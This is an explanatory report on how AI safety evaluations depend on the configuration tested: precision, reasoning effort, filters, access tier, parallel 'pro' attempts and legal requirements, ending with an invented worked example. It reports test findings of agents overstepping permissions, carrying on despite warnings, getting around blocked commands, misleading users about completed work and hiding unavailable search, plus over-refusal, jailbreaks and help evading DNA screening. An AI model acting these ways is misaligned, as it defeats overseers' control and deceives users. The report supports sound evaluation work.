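A filter that checks replies before users see them is quick to add and leaves the model unchanged. If it catches 80% of harmful answers, the unrepaired build's rate of harmful answers falls from 14% to 2.8%. The filter may catch a smaller share of harmful answers to jailbreaks, and any harmless replies it blocks add to the false refusals, so the operator has to test the model and filter together. A filter for dangerous content also won't catch ordinary false statements.

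Adding a safety prompt takes even less work. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and then adding one at use lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 12.7%, while their own repair lowered it to 7.6%. The prompt can also make a model refuse more requests of every kind, so it needs the same test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

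Outside safeguards, such as a filter or a prompt, suit hosted services, where the operator controls the software. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards, so a downloadable build has to pass the safety tests without them.

Withdrawal is the right choice when no version passes without unacceptable drawbacks. On a hosted service, the operator can remove the setting and send its requests to one that passed, including those the system would have switched to the failed setting automatically at busy times. A developer can't recall files already downloaded, but can mark the old file as unsafe and publish a tested replacement. Without a replacement, people who need a small file may use an untested third-party build.

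## Reporting which settings were tested

A safety result covers only the configuration tested, so anyone who publishes one should describe the configuration well enough for readers to compare it with their own. Ferrara wants evaluation rules to require disclosure of at least the precision tested. Precision alone isn't enough, because in Ferrara's tests of compressed models, turning on reasoning roughly halved stereotyping in some model families and made no difference in others.

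### What to write down

The table gives invented examples of entries that are too vague and entries that readers could use. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Build | "4-bit" | File name and checksum; AWQ; average of 4.5 bits per weight; 16-bit cache |
| Effort | "High" | High; median of 900 reasoning tokens; no reasoning in 4% of replies |
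| Width and depth | "Default" | Full width; router version 3; average of 28 layers on the prompt and 21 on the reply |
| Sampling | "Standard" | Temperature 0.7; five replies per prompt |
| Instructions | "System prompt on" | Full text of the system prompt; list of tools |
| Safeguards | "Safeguards on" | Input filter off; reply filter on; ordinary account; paid API |
| Software and date | "Latest version" | Program and version number; tested November 3–5 |
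| Scoring | "Judged by AI" | Judge's name and instructions; share of labels that a person checked |

A company that keeps its system prompt secret can still give it a version number, so that readers know when it changes.

The report should also list the configurations that users can reach but nobody tested, and explain how the testers chose which ones to test. A blank table cell could mean that the company does not offer the combination, that nobody tested it, or that someone tested it and left out the result.

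### Safeguards, instructions and access

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why results with safeguards on and off both matter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked early versions of the model for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The system refused every request with OpenAI's production safeguards on, but the first version of the model refused only 2.1% with the separate biological classifiers off. Earlier models had refused every request in the same test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

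A report that covered only the safeguarded system would have shown 100% throughout and missed the problem. The model's own refusals still matter because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. The 2.1% figure needs some explanation because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. This is less harmful than full compliance, but a user could still learn a usable method from it.

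Safeguards can affect capability scores too. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge for making biological weapons. The model scored 63.3%, below the company's warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knew, the score was 90%. Readers need both scores because the lower one partly reflects the model's safety training.

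Instructions can change a comparison between two models. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces for unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

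GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5.5 times GPT-6 Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Users get the policy by default, so the 2.7 figure is closer to what most of them will experience. The 5.5 figure is more relevant to a developer who writes new instructions for the model.

The type of account also affects how often a model refuses. OpenAI gives vetted security workers Daybreak Blue, a version of its service with fewer refusals. With ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky. A single refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra would therefore be misleading unless the report also stated the type of access.

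The programming interface can determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for unauthorized actions in its Responses API but not in its older Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some Responses API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. A report that monitoring was on is therefore incomplete unless it names the interface.

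### Effort levels in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The next table lists the effort levels that the text of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card gives for its main groups of results.

| Test | Effort named in the text | Safeguards or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | None | Without system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | None | Without production safeguards |
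| Repeating factual errors that users had flagged | Largest gains at "very low" reasoning settings | None named |
| Getting around restrictions | Max | Without system-level safeguards |
| Misleading users about completed work | Max | Without the developer prompt in OpenAI's own products |
| Signs of evaluation awareness, tested by Apollo Research | Extra high and max | None named |
| How well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Several levels, compared by reasoning length | Several kinds of monitor |

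Max effort is a reasonable choice for testing whether an agent oversteps its task, but it can miss failures to refuse that are more common at lower effort, as they were with gpt-oss-120b. The text gives no effort level for the refusal and jailbreak results, although effort could easily affect them.

The monitoring results show why a report should include the amount of reasoning as well as the effort level. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote much shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote little or none. A monitor that saw only the reasoning was worse at working out what GPT-6 Astra had done than what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. When OpenAI compared the two models at similar reasoning lengths, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Much of the difference at medium effort therefore came from how little GPT-6 Astra wrote.

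OpenAI gave a fuller breakdown for dots, a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Dots have a time budget as well as a reasoning budget, so the company repeated several tests with simulated deadlines.

| Failure | Max reasoning | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on despite a warning | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Did not admit that search was unavailable | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

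A larger time budget did not make either failure clearly more common, but the one-year result is weak evidence because the model spent less simulated time on its tasks. OpenAI warns that the model may have ignored warnings at a lower rate because it did less, rather than because it behaved better.

The number of tasks in a session mattered more. OpenAI gave dots a first task, several related ones and a final one, and the permissions the user gave often changed along the way. The agents moderately exceeded their permission in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. A report on an agent that works for days should therefore state how long its test sessions were.

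### Changes after the first results

A report should also list any changes made after publication. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because it had run those tests with the wrong configuration. It also updated several alignment tests. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs on the old version and 7.3% on the new version. Comparing one model's old figure with another model's new figure would mix the effect of changing the test with the difference between the models.

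The model can also change during testing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Results from before and after such a change need separate labels. SecureBio's report, for example, lists the two versions without classifiers as separate variants.

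### When parallel attempts count as the same model

Some services run several attempts at a problem at once and use them to produce one answer. OpenAI sells this as the "pro" version of its reasoning models. Its 2025 GPT-5 system card treats gpt-5-thinking-pro as a setting of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI considered the safety results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun most of the tests. But it reran the biological tests, because parallel attempts can raise a model's scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the company's High threshold for biological capability.

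For an earlier release, o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the system card for o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card should cover more than the model, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. After OpenAI later released GPT-5.4 Pro, critics pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had repeated the biological tests internally. For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI again relied mostly on results for the ordinary model, but tested the pro setting separately where parallel attempts could materially change the risk.

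This approach can be defended on the grounds that both versions use the same weights. The pro version, as outsiders understand it, adds software that collects several attempts and picks the best. If thorough testing shows that the model is safe inside an attacker's software, it should also be safe inside OpenAI's.

That argument is only as good as the tests of repeated attempts and the rule that picks the answer. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent chance u of producing a harmful answer, and the software makes k attempts. If it picks a harmful answer whenever there is one, perhaps because a full answer looks more helpful than a refusal, the chance that the user gets one is

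1 − (1 − u)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being harmful (u), the chance that at least one of eight attempts is harmful is 34%. If the software picks one of the eight at random, the chance that it returns a harmful answer stays at 5%. If it returns a harmful answer only when all eight attempts are harmful, the chance is practically zero. The spread of failures across prompts also matters, because a model that always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest has an average rate of 5% however many attempts it makes.

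The effect on capability can be larger. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. If the software can recognize the right answer, the pro version is far more capable than the ordinary one. OpenAI therefore had good reason to rerun the biological tests, and the same reasoning applies to any other dangerous skill near a threshold.

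Tests with repeated attempts can partly replace a test of the pro setting. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. If none of a model's eight ordinary attempts is harmful, software that returns one of them unchanged cannot return a harmful answer. This guarantee does not hold if the software combines parts of several attempts. Outsiders can also roughly approximate the pro setting by querying the ordinary model several times and having another model pick the best reply, although they cannot see the full reasoning that OpenAI's software may use.

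A developer that relies on the ordinary model's results should state how many attempts the pro version makes, how it produces the final answer, and which tests the developer did not repeat.

### Laws that rely on evaluations

A law that requires a safety evaluation also has to specify which configuration of the model must be tested. Ferrara notes that rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, but a developer may test a model at full precision and then release a compressed version.

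Whether such a law covers a particular build can depend on how it defines a model, whether the evaluation has to use the configuration that users get, and whether someone who changes a released model takes on duties. The last of these matters most for people who quantize open models. Basic rounding involves no training, so a rule based on the amount of additional training would probably exclude it, while a rule covering any change to the weights would include it. If a law does not address this, a developer's evaluation of the original model does not prove that the quantized build complies.

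When someone other than the original developer makes a quantized build of a model, that person is often the only one who knows the exact method and calibration text, so the developer may be unable to report them.

### A filled-in example

Heron-9B is an invented model. Its developer offers a hosted 16-bit version at three effort levels, a fast mode that skips layers, a half-width version for phones and a downloadable 4-bit file. The results below use the same checkpoint, system prompt, judge and temperature of 0.7. The developer tested each configuration on 700 harmful requests and 700 harmless requests that resemble them, with the reply filter off unless otherwise noted in the table. It chose a margin of 5 points for both measures.

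The brackets give the 90% interval for the change from the reference, in percentage points. A separate test measures misleading answers by asking the model about the same facts with and without giving it a reason to lie.

| Configuration | Median reasoning tokens (replies with none) | Unsafe responses | False refusals | Misleading answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, medium effort | 640 (2%) | 4.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | Reference |
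| 16-bit, low effort | 90 (41%) | 5.9% (+0.4 to +3.4) | 7.0% (−2.5 to +0.5) | NOT TESTED | Within margin for refusal and harm |
| 16-bit, high effort | 2,300 (0%) | 3.4% (−1.8 to +0.7) | 9.0% (−0.4 to +2.4) | NOT TESTED | Within margin for refusal and harm |
| 16-bit, medium effort, filter on | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | Unknown |
| Fast mode, medium effort | 650 (2%) | 12.0% (+5.8 to +10.2) | 6.0% (−4.0 to 0.0) | NOT TESTED | Failed and withdrawn |
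| Half width, medium effort | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | Unknown |
| 4-bit file, medium effort | 610 (3%) | 8.0% (+2.0 to +6.0) | 7.0% (−2.9 to +0.9) | NOT TESTED | Unresolved |
| 4-bit file, low effort | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | Unknown |
| 4-bit file, high effort | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

The developer approved low and high effort after seeing which configurations passed, so those two results need a correction for the four comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance level by four raises the upper limit for unsafe responses at low effort from +3.4 to +3.9 points, which is still inside the margin, and high effort still passes too.

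Hosted users normally have the filter on, but the table has no result for that configuration. If the filter blocks some harmless replies, these users will see a false-refusal rate higher than the reported 8.0%.

The developer was right to leave the cells marked as untested, because the 4-bit file and low effort could interact. Adding their separate increases to the reference rate gives an estimate of 9.9% unsafe responses for the combination, but that is a guess.

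The test of the 4-bit file at medium effort was inconclusive. If the true increase is 4 points, the developer would need about 6,100 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5. Testing an 8-bit file would probably be a better use of the developer's time.
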